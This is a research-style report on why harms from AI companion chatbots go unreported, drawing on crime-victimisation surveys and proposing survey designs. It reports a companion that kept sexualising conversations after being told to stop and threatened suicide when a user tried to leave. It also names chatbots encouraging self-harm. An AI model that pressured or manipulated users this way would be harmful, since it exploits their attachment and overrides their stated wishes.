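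Only 6.1% of women who had suffered physical or sexual violence by a partner had reported it to the police, according to FRA's *EU-wide survey highlights scale of psychological, economic, and cyber violence against women*. For violence by anyone else, the figure was 11.3%. Women who did not go to the police may still have told someone, since victims in EU surveys tell friends far more often than they tell the police or other officials.

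FRA lists shame, self-blame, fear and a lack of trust in the police, in that order, as the reasons women cited most often for not reporting. Some also didn't know about support networks or had no access to them. Little can be concluded from shame coming first, because one woman can have several of these reasons at once, and the survey can't record shame as a reason for women who were too ashamed to tell the interviewer what happened.

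### Why the US figure for partner violence is 60.8%

In the 2024 NCVS, the police learned of 60.8% of violent victimisations by a current or former partner, about ten times the EU's 6.1%. Sampling error can't explain the gap, since the US confidence interval runs from about 45% to 76%. Differences between countries and their police forces may explain some of it, but the two surveys also measured different things.

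The US figure is a share of victimisations and the EU figure a share of women. In the US survey, 416,580 people suffered 782,900 victimisations by partners, an average of almost two each. If one of ten victims suffers ten assaults, all known to the police, and the other nine suffer one each and tell nobody, the police know about 10 of 19 victimisations, or 53%, but only one victim in ten has reported anything. The share of victims who report can also be the higher of the two. If all ten suffered two assaults and each reported one, the shares would be 50% of victimisations and 100% of victims.

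The surveys also cover different periods, the past six months in the US and women's lives since age 15 in the EU. Many older women in the EU sample will have described violence from decades ago, when the police may have been less willing to listen.

The definitions also differ. The US figure includes male victims and counts robberies and threats as well as assaults. It also includes cases where someone other than the victim called the police or officers were already there, whereas the EU figure covers women's own reports.

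Finally, the NCVS is presented as a survey about crime. People who think of a partner's violence as a private matter may not mention it, and they are also the least likely to have called the police. FRA and EIGE note that general crime surveys tend to capture women's experiences only to a limited extent, particularly when they aren't designed to record partner violence in detail. Most of the missing cases would be unreported ones, so omitting them would raise the US reporting rate. None of these sources shows how much each cause contributes to the tenfold gap.

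### Why no multiplier can be borrowed

Consider the 800 Replika reviews that complained of sexual harassment. Suppose an analyst treats them as the reported cases and divides by a reporting rate to get the total:

| Reporting rate borrowed | Rate | Implied total |
|---|---|---|
| US, partner violence, 2024 | 60.8% | about 1,300 |
| US, rape and sexual assault, 2023 | 46.0% | about 1,700 |
| US, rape and sexual assault, 2024 | 23.6% | about 3,400 |
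| EU, violence by non-partners | 11.3% | about 7,100 |
| EU, partner violence | 6.1% | about 13,100 |

The largest total is ten times the smallest. Using a single row still leaves a wide range, because the confidence interval by itself around the 2024 rate for rape and sexual assault gives totals from about 2,100 to 8,200.

There is also no reason to think that the true figure falls within the table's range. All five rates describe how often the police learn of violence, not how often people review an app. Harassed users might write reviews far more often than victims call the police, because a review takes little effort, or far less often, because most people never review any app.

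The surveys do support the weaker conclusion that official counts can miss most intimate harms. The size of the gap varies with the harm, the year and the question asked, so anyone who needs a figure for chatbots will have to measure it directly.

### What surveys of chatbot users already measure

None of the chatbot surveys described so far measures both harm and reporting across a whole population. Pew's surveys measure use. Elon University asked about some effects, such as feeling less in touch with reality, but its published figures don't show whom people told. Willoughby and colleagues asked whether partners knew about the chatbot, which measures whether people hide having one, not whether they hide being harmed by it.

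Common Sense Media's survey of 9- to 17-year-olds comes closest to a victimisation survey. It has the same two stages in a simpler form, with a question about content that wasn't okay followed by one about telling a trusted adult, and is a good place to start.

The first question relies on the child's own judgement of what is okay, so a 13-year-old who found a chatbot's sexual attention flattering might answer no. It also sets no time limit, so the answers can't produce an annual rate. The follow-up leaves out reports to companies and regulators. Only about 140 children answered it, so the 33% figure for telling an adult has a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way, even if one treats the survey as a simple random sample.

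### Six questions about acts

A survey of chatbot harms could begin with the six questions below. Everyone who has used any chatbot in the past six months should get them, whether or not they would call it a companion.

In the past six months:

1. Did a chatbot send you a sexual or violent message or picture that you didn't want?
2. Did a chatbot encourage you to hurt yourself, or help you plan to?
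3. Did you lose sleep, skip work or school, or cancel plans with other people so that you could keep talking to a chatbot?
4. Did a chatbot that you talked to regularly disappear, or start to behave like a different character, after a company changed something?
5. Did anyone see your private conversations with a chatbot without your permission?
6. Did anything else happen with a chatbot that upset you or caused you a problem? Please include it even if you aren't sure that it matters.

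The questions avoid the words "harm", "abuse" and "addiction" so that people don't have to judge what happened before describing it. The last question copies a prompt in the NCVS, which invites people to mention an attack even if they are not certain it was a crime. Some questions combine two or three acts to save space. A longer survey should split them, since the US field test got more "yes" answers when it asked about things separately.

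A "yes" doesn't establish harm. Plenty of people have stayed up too late talking to a chatbot and been fine. So each "yes" should lead to some follow-up questions:

- How often did it happen, and in which month was the latest occasion?
- What happened, in a sentence or two?
- What effect did it have, if any: an injury, distress that lasted more than a few days, lost money, trouble with other people?
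- Did you think at the time that the chatbot or the company had done something wrong? Do you think so now?
- Whom have you told: nobody, a partner, friend or relative, people online, a therapist or doctor, the company, a regulator or the police?
- If you didn't tell the company or an official body, why not?

The question about then and now adapts a question the Bureau of Justice Statistics added to the NCVS about whether the victim considered the incident a crime at the time and whether they do now. The redesigned NCVS also has separate questions about telling friends and family and telling people in a position to help. The question about why people stayed silent should list embarrassment about what happened separately from embarrassment about having the chatbot, because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

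These answers would give the first three of the four probabilities that make up the recorded share. The fourth is the probability that the body records the complaint, and measuring it requires the body's own files.

### Survey mode, sample and recall period

The best way to run the survey is probably a web form that people fill in alone on their own phones. The EU survey used trained female interviewers to put women at ease. But someone with a chatbot boyfriend may expect any interviewer to find the relationship ridiculous, and a form would avoid that worry. Teams should test whether people disclose more on a form, since some open up more to a sympathetic person.

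Web forms also make careless answers easier. The Bureau of Justice Statistics has tested a web version of the NCVS, partly to learn how many people showed signs of inattention. Even a few careless answers can greatly inflate the estimate for a rare harm. If 1% of users have suffered a harm and 1% of the others tick "yes" by mistake, about half of the "yes" answers are wrong. Researchers can remove some of these errors by excluding cases in which the written description doesn't match the tick.

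Privacy at home matters as much as privacy from the interviewer. The NCVS interviews everyone in a household, so a violent partner may learn what the interviewers ask. A chatbot survey should choose one person per household, and the invitation should describe the topic as technology and daily life, because many users have partners who don't know about the chatbot. Parents will usually have to give consent for teenagers, and they should know the topic but never see the answers. The page that asks about self-harm should list a crisis line. Before respondents begin, researchers should decide whether any answer would make them break confidentiality, and tell respondents what they decided.

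Respondents should come from a random sample of the population. Volunteers from a forum or support group can help test the wording of the questions, but they have already found a place to talk, so their answers can't be used to estimate how many people haven't found one.

The sample has to be large, because a reporting rate depends only on those who were harmed. The number of harmed respondents needed is roughly

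n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

where p is the expected share who reported and m is the margin of error. To estimate a share near 50% to within 10 points takes 96 people. If 2% of chatbot users had suffered one of these harms in six months, the survey would need 4,800 users. About half of American adults use chatbots, so that means about 9,600 adults, and more once weighting reduces the precision.

Pew's survey of 5,119 adults included only about 200 people who used a chatbot for companionship. If a tenth of them had suffered a harm, an estimate near 50% based on those 20 people would have a margin of error of about 22 points either way. It would be cheaper to put one question about chatbot use to a large existing panel and send the full survey to those who say yes. Researchers could invite a higher proportion of companionship users and young adults, then weight the results to correct for it.

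A survey of any size will miss some people, including those who have died or are in hospital, and others will refuse. In the 2025 NCVS, according to Truman and Tapp, 53% of eligible households took part, and 78% of eligible people within them, which comes to about 41% overall. Weighting can correct for age or region, but it can't fully correct for any tendency of ashamed people to decline.

**Recall period.** Six months, the period the NCVS uses, is a sensible default. A longer period catches more cases, but people forget minor incidents and misdate vivid ones, so that something from last year gets counted in the past six months. Chatbot users have an advantage over victims of violence here, because many can check the date in their chat history. A short period also suits products that change every few months, since a harm from two years ago may involve a chatbot that no longer exists. But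 dependence develops slowly, and people may recognise it only afterwards, so question 3 should have a second version about whether this has ever happened.

Before the main survey, researchers could run a split-sample pilot, giving a random half of the sample the six questions and asking the other half only whether a chatbot had harmed them in the past six months. Everything else, including the follow-ups and the survey mode, should stay the same. The pilot could then isolate the effect of the wording, which the US redesign could not do because it changed too many things at once.

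Even a good survey would give only an imprecise multiplier for estimating the number of people harmed from the number of formal reports. Suppose a survey of 10,000 adults found 100 whom a chatbot had harmed, five of whom had told the company or an official body. The share reported would be 5%, with a 95% interval from about 1.6% to 11.3%, so each formal report could represent anywhere from 9 to 61 harmed people. But the same survey would already provide a direct estimate that 1% of adults had been harmed, give or take 0.2 points, so there would be no need to multiply complaints.

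## Judging how far shame and stigma keep people silent

Women in the EU survey cited shame more often than any other reason for not going to the police. But people use the word "shame" for different things. A woman may blame herself for the harm, or she may feel no guilt but expect other people to blame or mock her. People also use the word when she doesn't see what happened as a wrong and so thinks she has nothing to report. That isn't shame, although shame can contribute to it, because it is less painful to decide that nothing much happened.

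People who blame themselves need different help from people who expect others to blame them. An interviewee in *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, had told their adult children about using AI for business but not about the romance, because "for me it isn't a problem, but for them, it might be". Reassuring this person that they have done nothing wrong would not help, since they already think so.

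### What research on sexual violence can and can't show

Wieberneit, Thal and colleagues (2024), in *Silenced Survivors*, reviewed research on the rape and sexual assault of adult women in Western countries, published between January 2013 and August 2023. They screened 8,655 articles and kept 28 studies, which covered every stage from the decision to report to sentencing. Fifteen of the studies gave reasons for not reporting, and the reviewers found 30 different barriers in them. These were the most common:

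| Barrier to reporting | Number of studies (out of 15) |
|---|---|
| Fear of consequences, such as getting into trouble, losing someone or being in danger | 12 |
| Self-blame, shame or guilt | 11 |
| Minimising or denying what happened | 11 |
| Fear of mistreatment by police, lawyers or others in the justice system | 8 |
| Fear that others will blame or humiliate them | 7 |
| Fear that nobody will believe them | 7 |
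| Failure of the justice system to hold perpetrators to account | 7 |
| Not knowing how or where to report | 6 |
| Wish to avoid a stigma or label | 6 |
| Lack of evidence | 6 |

Self-blame and minimising each appear in 11 of the 15 studies. Expected blame looks less common, partly because the table splits it into two categories, fear of blame and the wish to avoid a label. Nine studies list at least one of these categories.

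The table shows how many studies mentioned a barrier, not how many women it stopped, so a study of five students counts as much as a study of 441 women. The smaller study lists self-blame, fear of blame and the wish to avoid a label. The study of 441, the largest in the review, lists none of these shame-related barriers, though it does list a need for privacy, which may conceal some embarrassment. Many studies didn't say how many participants named each barrier, and the studies differed too much in other ways for Wieberneit and colleagues to pool their results statistically.

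The ranking also depends on how the reviewers grouped the answers. Fear of consequences may come first partly because it combines several different fears. And several of the studies, including the largest, covered only women who had not gone to the police. Women who did go may have felt just as ashamed, so these studies can't show whether shame kept the others from going.

Rodríguez, Mclean and colleagues (2024), in *Experiences of women sexual assault survivors with police in the early aftermath*, questioned 630 women six weeks after an assault for which they had sought emergency care in the United States. Three quarters had wanted to speak to the police. Of the 158 who had not, 25% said they had been too upset or embarrassed, and 17% said they had been confused or unsure whether it was an assault. So about 40 women, or 6% of the sample, gave being upset or embarrassed as a reason.

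That is a small share, but the study could not have included women too ashamed to tell anyone, because every woman in it had gone for help within 72 hours and let a nurse collect evidence. It does show that some women can't bring themselves to go to the police even after telling a nurse.

### When people expect blame and report anyway

Victims who expect to be blamed have good reason to. *Attributions of Blame in Stranger and Acquaintance Rape* (Persson and Dhingra, 2020) combined 31 studies with a total of 13,872 participants, who typically read a short description of a rape and rated how far the victim was to blame. Participants blamed victims who knew the rapist more than victims who did not, by 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.65). If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person judging an acquaintance rape blamed the victim more than about 67% of those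 judging a stranger rape. Among acquaintance rapes, how well the victim knew the rapist made no clear difference to the blame.

Most of the studies were weak, with an average quality score of 7.8 out of 22, and students were by far the most common participants. Participants judged invented cases, so the results don't show that blame keeps real victims silent. But most rape victims know the rapist, so most can expect the harsher judgment found in these studies.

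Male victims face a further stigma. Mgolozeli and Duma (2020), in *They all laughed and asked me if I enjoyed having sex*, interviewed 11 men in Tshwane, South Africa, who had gone to a care centre within a week of being raped. The men described fear of stigma and ridicule, worry about their reputations, and internalised homophobia. All 11 nevertheless reported the rape to the police, and eight opened a criminal case.

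The care centres help people to report, so the sample can't be used to estimate how many men stay silent. But it shows that a person can expect ridicule and still report if the reason is strong enough. Several of these men feared that the rapist would come back or kill them. Chatbot users seldom have such a pressing reason, because many can stop the harm by deleting the app, so the same shame might keep more of them silent.

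### What companion users say

*She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of heavy ChatGPT and Replika users, identifies social stigma as one of the tensions in their accounts. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, by Dayeon Eom, Julianne Renner and Sedona Chinn of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes that stigma in more detail. In November 2025 they interviewed 20 adults who had used AI companions for between four months and five years. They recruited participants through eight Reddit communities, without paying them. Participants could talk by phone or by video with their cameras off, which may have made it easier for embarrassed users to take part.

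One participant, a therapist, was called "double-crazy" by their support group. Another found it hard to tell people about the companion because others think "you have a deviation". A participant with healthy relationships was bothered most by the assumption that companion users can't get along with people. One woman deleted her first post about her companion within two hours because it drew abuse, including threats.

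Some of the disapproval is of AI use in general and has little to do with romance. One of the 20 was careful about where to share insights from an AI, especially in queer and progressive circles. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes a young man with an AI boyfriend who lied to his artist friends because they were strongly against AI. For people like him, complaining about a chatbot would mean admitting that they use one.

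Safety features can also make users feel judged. When a safety system took over one user's conversation, the tone changed and a blue badge appeared, and the user felt "stigmatized just for having a feeling". The user still filed a formal complaint against OpenAI under the Americans with Disabilities Act.

Eom and colleagues argue that stigma cuts users off from people who could help them make sense of what is happening, and so leaves them more dependent on the platform and on other users. If so, stigma would make people less likely to recognise a harm as well as less likely to report it. That is plausible, but the evidence is 20 accounts from people who belonged to companion communities and mostly still valued their companions. Anyone who had left after a severe harm was unlikely to see the invitation to take part.

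Chen and Hiniker's interviews with 16 people who had an AI partner at some point between the ages of 18 and 25 give clearer examples of self-blame. One woman felt guilty that she could not separate herself from her companion. A man who had turned to his companion during exams later wished he had never needed it. He said that other people have exams too, and that this was "the choice I made". He was blaming himself for the relationship, not for anything the chatbot had done to him. Someone who thinks this way could easily blame a later harm on their own bad decision.

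Other users notice bad treatment but see it as a problem within the relationship. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), which draws on the same 16 people, describes two women who objected when their companions kept turning conversations sexual. One argued with hers about it, and the chatbot replied that sexuality was part of its nature. The other told hers to stop. It apologised but then started again, and it later threatened suicide when she wanted to break up. In their accounts, both women were quarrelling with a partner rather than with the company that made the product.

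Users of Chinese-language companions sometimes make excuses for the software's faults. In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, one interviewee blamed a companion's unreliable memory on him "having a bad day". Another invented a car crash and amnesia to avoid admitting that the software had lost track of their conversations. These were technical faults, but the same habit could conceal a harm, because a person who thinks her companion was in a bad mood has no reason to contact a regulator.

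### What other people think of companion users

*Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, an analysis of YouTube comments about AI intimacy, found that some commenters called companion users delusional or creepy. Others defended them, asking why human relationships should be the standard when so many are dishonest or cold. Comments are a poor guide to public opinion because people with strong views write most of them, but they can still affect users who read them. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees had read comments saying that people turn to AI because nobody loves them. She felt ashamed and began to question whether what she was doing was okay.

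Some people who use AI for personal purposes seem to disapprove of such use themselves. One respondent whom Elon University classed as a companion user called the idea of AI being anything personal "abhorrent".

Eom and colleagues also cite *From moral panic to normalization* (2026), in which Novozhilova, Vu and Katz compared users of AI companionship apps with non-users. They draw on it to argue that stigma makes attachment to a chatbot seem embarrassing or pathological, so users find it harder to describe their distress as a legitimate harm. This step matters most for reporting. Attitudes toward companion users can't establish it alone, because they don't show what those users do after something goes wrong.

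### Stigma of victimhood and stigma of use

Stigma of victimhood is disgrace attached to having been harmed, so it begins with the harm. Stigma of use comes from having a chatbot companion at all, so a user can feel it for years before anything goes wrong, and may already have lied to friends or a partner to avoid it. *If I Can See You* (2026) points out that other people learn of text or voice companionship mainly by overhearing it, or when the user shows or mentions it to them. A user who says nothing can therefore usually keep it secret, but a complaint could reveal it.

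The stigma of using a companion chatbot can suppress complaints even about harms that aren't embarrassing in themselves, such as a billing error or a data leak, because the user has to name the product to complain. It may also distort comparisons between products. Someone harmed by ChatGPT can say they were using it for work, but a Replika user has fewer such explanations available. If the stigma has a large effect, complaint counts will make companion apps look safer than they are relative to general assistants.

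People harmed during other stigmatised activities have a similar problem. A sex worker who reports a rape may have to reveal her work to the police. Wieberneit and colleagues reviewed eight studies of police investigations, and in four of them being a sex worker was a barrier to investigation because officers doubted the victim's credibility. One officer said that a victim's place in society made no difference, "except where the female is a prostitute and is raped".

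So revealing a stigmatised activity can harm the person who reveals it. But this evidence is about what the police do after a report, and none of the 15 studies of reporting lists sex work as a reason for not reporting. Many of those studies sampled students, so they may have included few or no sex workers.

Drinking offers a slightly better test, although it carries less stigma. Three of the 15 studies list intoxication as a barrier to reporting. Another surveyed 130 undergraduate women who said that someone had sex with them at a party after they had drunk too much, and who had not reported it. Their reasons included self-blame, fear of blame and not wanting to be labelled. A report would have revealed the drinking as well as the rape. But the study had no comparison group of sober victims, so it can't show how much the drinking added to the women's reluctance to report.

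Even a very strong stigma against using companion chatbots might account for only a small part of the missing reports. In the survey by Willoughby and colleagues, 30% of partnered users said their partner knew nothing about the chatbot. Suppose 1,000 users are harmed and the same share, 300, hide their chatbot use. If those 300 never report a harm and 5% of the other 700 do, there are 35 reports. If the 300 also reported at a rate of 5%, there would be 50. Removing the stigma would raise the number of reports by 43%, but 95% of the harms would still go unreported.

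Stigma about using a chatbot could explain more than that only if it also silences people whose partners already know they use one. It may well do so, since telling a partner about a chatbot is easier than describing it to an official. The 5% is invented, but the 43% doesn't depend on it. The 43% follows from assuming that 30% of users report nothing and would otherwise report at the same rate as everyone else.

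### Users who are open about it

Many companion users don't hide their use. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Does loving an AI companion sound crazy?* (2026) reports that more than 23,000 people signed a petition asking OpenAI not to retire GPT-4o, a model that many users found unusually warm. Some of Eom and colleagues' interviewees were defiant. One blamed the hostility on discomfort with neurodivergent women who are openly sexual on their own terms. Another resented people who assume that companion users have a pathology and need rescuing.

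People who are open about having a companion may still keep quiet about harm. The petition was about losing a companion, a harm people can complain about while defending the relationship. Signing with thousands of others is also easier than describing an unwanted sexual message alone. And users who are proud of their relationship may keep quiet because critics could use the complaint as proof that such relationships are sick. They would probably report more readily to a body that doesn't treat attachment to a chatbot as an illness.

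Stigma can also move complaints into private spaces without preventing them. As public interest in AI relationships grew, participants in *Large Language Lovers* came to prefer private or invite-only forums, where they felt safer from harassment. Researchers who count public Reddit posts would then find fewer complaints, even if users complained to one another as much as before.

### What would show that stigma reduces reporting

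Interviews can show that users feel stigma and that some hide their companions, but not how many more people would report a harm if they felt no stigma. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* acknowledges that stigma may have affected both who took part and what they chose to share, so the most ashamed users are probably missing from this research.

A survey could better measure the effect of stigma by asking harmed users who else knew, before the harm, that they used a chatbot. If the stigma of chatbot use reduces reporting, people who had kept their use secret should report less often than people who had not. The question has to be about the time before the harm, because reporting may itself end the secrecy. Researchers would also need to compare harms of similar severity, because a worse harm may cause more shame but also give people more reason to report, which could hide the effect of the shame.

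The survey could also compare people who suffered the same act in different settings, such as an unwanted sexual message from a romantic companion chatbot or from a homework assistant. Stigma of victimhood should be roughly similar in both, but stigma of use should be much stronger with the companion. Attachment to the companion could also discourage reports, so the survey would have to measure it separately.

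An experiment would give the strongest evidence. An organisation that already takes complaints could randomly show half of its visitors a form that begins by asking about their relationship with the chatbot, and the other half a form that asks only what happened. The number of visitors needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

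n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who complete each form. If 40% complete one and 50% the other, each group needs about 385 people. But anyone who opens a complaint form has already overcome some of their reluctance, so the experiment would probably understate the effect of stigma.

Researchers could use a general survey to find harmed users, including those who would never look for a reporting form, and invite them to report. Detecting a rise in reporting from 5% to 10% would take about 430 harmed people in each of two groups. If 2% of chatbot users had suffered a harm, researchers would need to survey about 43,000 users to find that many.

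Varying the invitation could also help separate the two kinds of stigma. Each person would be randomly assigned to read that what happened was not their fault, that many people have chatbot companions, both sentences, or neither. If only the second sentence increased reports, the stigma of using a companion would be the likelier obstacle. If neither sentence made a difference, stigma might not matter much, or a single sentence might be too little to relieve it. Asking people afterwards how embarrassed they felt would help show which.

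## Judging what people fear will follow a report

Someone who feels no shame about a harm may still keep quiet because reporting it could make life worse. They may face reprisals, such as another attack by an ex-partner. A report can also hurt the person who made it without anyone meaning to punish them. For example, if a company responds to complaints about sexual messages by turning off romance for everybody, a user who complained may lose a companion. Keeping the person's name secret can prevent many reprisals, but it won't stop a company from changing its product.

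Companion users also fear some things that happen to people who have never reported anything. A simple check is to ask whether the same thing would have happened if the person had said nothing.

### What victims of violence fear

Fear of consequences was the most common barrier to reporting in the research on rape that Wieberneit and colleagues reviewed. In a survey by the US National Domestic Violence Hotline, described in Social Work Today, survivors who hesitated to call the police often feared reprisal, eviction, arrest or losing custody of their children. Some worried about their immigration status.

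Only some of these consequences would come from the abuser. A landlord may evict the victim, the police may arrest her along with the attacker, and a court decides who gets custody of the children. A victim who lives on her partner's wages can lose them if he goes to jail. At work or in the armed forces, colleagues and superiors can punish a victim with worse duties or a stalled career. A man who denies an accusation can also sue his accuser for defamation.

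Crime surveys capture this variety poorly. *Does the National Crime Victimization Survey Capture the Reality of Sexual Violence?* (2025) compares the survey's categories with the reasons people gave online under the hashtag #WhyIDidntReport, and points to evidence that victimisation surveys miss some of the most important reasons. The US survey also leaves out people living in military barracks, so it may miss a soldier who fears her own unit.

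### How many name fear as a reason

The US Justice Department has published several figures for the share of unreported cases in which fear kept the victim from going to the police. The highest are in *Victimizations Not Reported to the Police, 2006–2010* (Langton, Berzofsky and colleagues, 2012). *Female Victims of Sexual Violence, 1994-2010* (Planty, Langton and colleagues) covers only women and girls, and *Police Response to Domestic Violence, 2006–2015* (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2017) covers domestic violence. PBS's *Justice Department* (2014) reported a figure for sexual assault on campus.

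| Unreported cases | Years covered | Reason given | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner violence | 2006–10 | Fear of reprisal or of getting the offender in trouble | 38% |
| Rape and sexual assault | 2006–10 | Fear of reprisal or of getting the offender in trouble | 28% |
| Rape and sexual assault, female victims | 2005–10 | Fear of reprisal | 20% |
| Domestic violence | 2006–15 | Fear of reprisal | 19% |
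| Campus sexual assault | Published in 2014 | Fear of reprisal | About 20% |

All of these figures predate the #MeToo movement of 2017, which may have changed what victims expect to happen. The domestic violence figure uses answers up to 2015, and the first three figures use answers up to 2010. At least the first four rows draw on the same survey in overlapping years, so they are not independent.

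The 38% for partner violence combines fear of reprisal with reluctance to get the offender in trouble, so only some of these victims feared an attack. The 2017 report separates the two reasons and finds that victims of domestic violence kept quiet to protect the offender in 21% of unreported cases and out of fear of reprisal in 19%. These add up to 40%, close to the combined figure, though the comparison is rough because domestic violence includes attacks by relatives and some victims may have given both reasons. It suggests that about half of the 38% were protecting the offender.

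Fear depends heavily on who the offender is and what he did. In Langton and colleagues' figures, the combined reason accounted for 6% of unreported violence by strangers, compared with the 38% for partners. It accounted for 42% of unreported cases in which the offender had a weapon and injured the victim, but only 8% of those with neither weapon nor injury. In domestic violence, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, fear of reprisal alone was the reason in 13% of unreported simple assaults and 31% of unreported serious violence, and in 61% of unreported cases among women with a serious injury. Dangerous attacks are still more likely than others to reach the police. Langton and colleagues found that 31% of cases with both a weapon and an injury went unreported, compared with 59% of those with neither.

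Violence at work seems to be an exception, with only 4% of unreported cases attributed to the combined reason. But that figure covers all violence at work, presumably including assaults by customers and patients, so it doesn't measure how often a woman keeps quiet about a manager who controls her job.

Multiplying these shares by the share of cases that went unreported shows how much underreporting fear and concern for the offender could explain. The police did not learn of 46% of partner violence in 2006–10, and 38% of that is about 17% of all partner violence. If all those victims had gone to the police, the reported share would have risen from 54% to about 71%. The same calculation for rape and sexual assault (0.65 × 0.28) gives 18%, which would have raised the reported share from 35% to 53%. Fear and concern for the offender are major causes of underreporting, but nearly half of sexual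 violence would have gone unreported without them.

### Why fear doesn't measure frequency

All these percentages describe what people who stayed silent expected. The actual frequency of reprisal is a different number:

reprisal rate = people who reported and then suffered a reprisal ÷ people who reported

None of the Justice Department figures above measure this. Even a survey of people who had reported would probably underestimate it, because those in the greatest danger are the most likely to have stayed silent.

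Suppose that 200 of 1,000 victims face a 50% chance of reprisal if they report, and the other 800 face a 5% chance. (These numbers are invented.) None of the 200 dares to report, but half of the 800 do, and 20 of those 400 (5%) suffer a reprisal. If all 1,000 had reported, 140 (14%) would have suffered one. A researcher who interviewed only the people who reported could conclude that the 200 had exaggerated the danger, even though their risk was ten times the rate the researcher found.

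Fear of the offender also leads some victims to report. Planty and colleagues found that 28% of the sexual violence reported to police was reported to protect the victim from future attacks, and another 25% to stop the attack or keep it from getting worse. Most chatbot users don't need such protection, so fear of even a small or unlikely consequence could keep them from reporting.

### Which of companion users' fears have come true

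A chatbot can't physically retaliate against a user who reports it, so any reprisal has to come from the public, the company, or someone in the user's life. Most of the evidence comes from the 20 interviews in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, which can show that something happens but not how often. The table grades each fear by whether what people fear has happened to companion users at all, and whether it happened because they reported a harm.

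| Possible cost | Has it happened? | Did a report cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public harassment and doxxing | Yes, by users' accounts | Not in the known cases, which followed posts about having a companion or have no stated cause |
| Ban from the chatbot itself | No known case | – |
| Block from a company's forum | Yes, by one user's account | Yes, by the same account |
| Restrictive safety response | Yes, several accounts | No, the conversation triggered it |
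| Chats reaching a partner, employer or court | Court: yes. Partner or employer: no known case | Partly, when someone sues |
| Chats passing to a new company | Planned, at Character.AI | No |
| Loss or change of the companion | Yes, for many users | Possibly at Replika, through a regulator |

### Harassment by the public

One woman Eom and colleagues interviewed, the one who deleted her first post about her companion, had shared a screenshot of a conversation with it. Strangers called her psychotic and told her to see a therapist. She also said she had received threats of death, rape and doxxing (publishing someone's personal details against their will). She said another woman in her Discord group had been doxxed and got harassing letters in the mail.

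The first account is first-hand and the second is hearsay, though specific enough to take seriously. Neither woman is known to have reported a harm. The screenshot drew abuse because it revealed an AI companion, so the same critics might be kinder to a complaint about a chatbot, which they could treat as proof that they were right. Such a complaint might also anger other companion users.

A complaint to a regulator normally stays out of public view, so the fear of harassment applies mainly to forum posts, press interviews and lawsuits. But a user who has seen others threatened may not trust an official form to stay private. The fear would then reduce formal reports even if nobody had been harassed for making one.

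### Account bans and safety responses

A user who reports a sexual or violent exchange may have to hand over a transcript, and the transcript may show that the user broke the company's rules too. The user could reasonably worry that the company will close the account. There seem to be no documented cases of this happening to a companion user who reported a harm.

That is weak reassurance because so few complaints are on record. If ten users had complained and none had lost an account, the true rate of bans among users who complain could still be as high as 26%. At that rate, all ten would keep their accounts about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

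The closest thing to a documented reprisal by a company comes from a user who had trouble with companions on several platforms. According to this user, when people raised problems in the forums, the developers deleted negative posts and blocked even people asking questions in good faith. If that is accurate, it meets the definition of a reprisal, because the developers penalized people for complaining. The penalty was fairly small, since losing a forum is less serious than losing the companion. But other users can see a block, or at least notice that someone has vanished, and may decide to keep their own problems to themselves.

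Safety responses are better documented, but they aren't reprisals for complaining. The ChatGPT user who objected to the blue badge and the change of tone had shown emotion in a conversation and had not yet complained to anyone. "It feels like a punishment", the user told the interviewers, and said they expected to get what they paid for. They called it "digital redlining" when people who raise sensitive subjects find their conversations increasingly restricted. Another participant said that filters had interrupted a harmless discussion of female sexual health.

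These interventions may well protect some people in danger, and 20 interviews with committed users are not a fair test of that. But they may also discourage reporting. A user who finds that the chatbot turns colder when she is honest about her distress may not mention it next time, and her chat log will then contain less evidence if something goes wrong. She may also expect a complaint to make the chatbot colder, since it goes to the same company. One participant preferred Google's Gemini, where legal or medical warnings appear in a fixed banner and the chatbot's tone stays the same.

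### Private chats in other hands

For many users, the chat log is the most damaging thing that could become public. Henriksen and colleagues found that users told Replika about their mental health and sexual preferences, much as they might tell a partner. Reporting a harm can mean showing some of this to a stranger, and the user can't be sure who else will see it.

There is no known case of a partner or employer seeing a user's chats because the user had reported something. But a report could easily expose a user by accident. A reply from a complaints office might appear on a tablet shared with a partner who didn't know about the chatbot. An employer could find out if the user complained from a work account.

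Exposure in court is a more realistic worry. A person who sues over what a chatbot said will usually need the conversation as evidence, and passages from it can end up in public documents. The company's lawyers may also search the user's other conversations for signs that something else caused the distress. In a divorce or custody case, the other side might ask for the chats too, but they could do that even if the user had never complained about the chatbot.

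Character.AI is bankrupt, and its sale, now under way, gives users another reason to worry about who holds their records. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported for *Fortune* that the company was offering its platform together with private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts. The package included location-related data and the internal risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, and California's said the company had promised users not to sell their data.

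The first bidder to emerge was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before Character.AI selected it. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer confidential. The terms at that stage did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections or honour users' requests to delete their data, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), a statement from Oregon's Department of Justice. Oregon had already secured a court-appointed monitor to review the proposed sale of the data, as *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) announced.

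Character.AI announced on December 2 that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The buyer will receive adults' chat histories, but not the accounts or data of users under 18. Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says the records are being transferred so that people can keep using their accounts and characters, and that the buyer is committed to high privacy standards. The court has not yet approved the deal, and a hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8.

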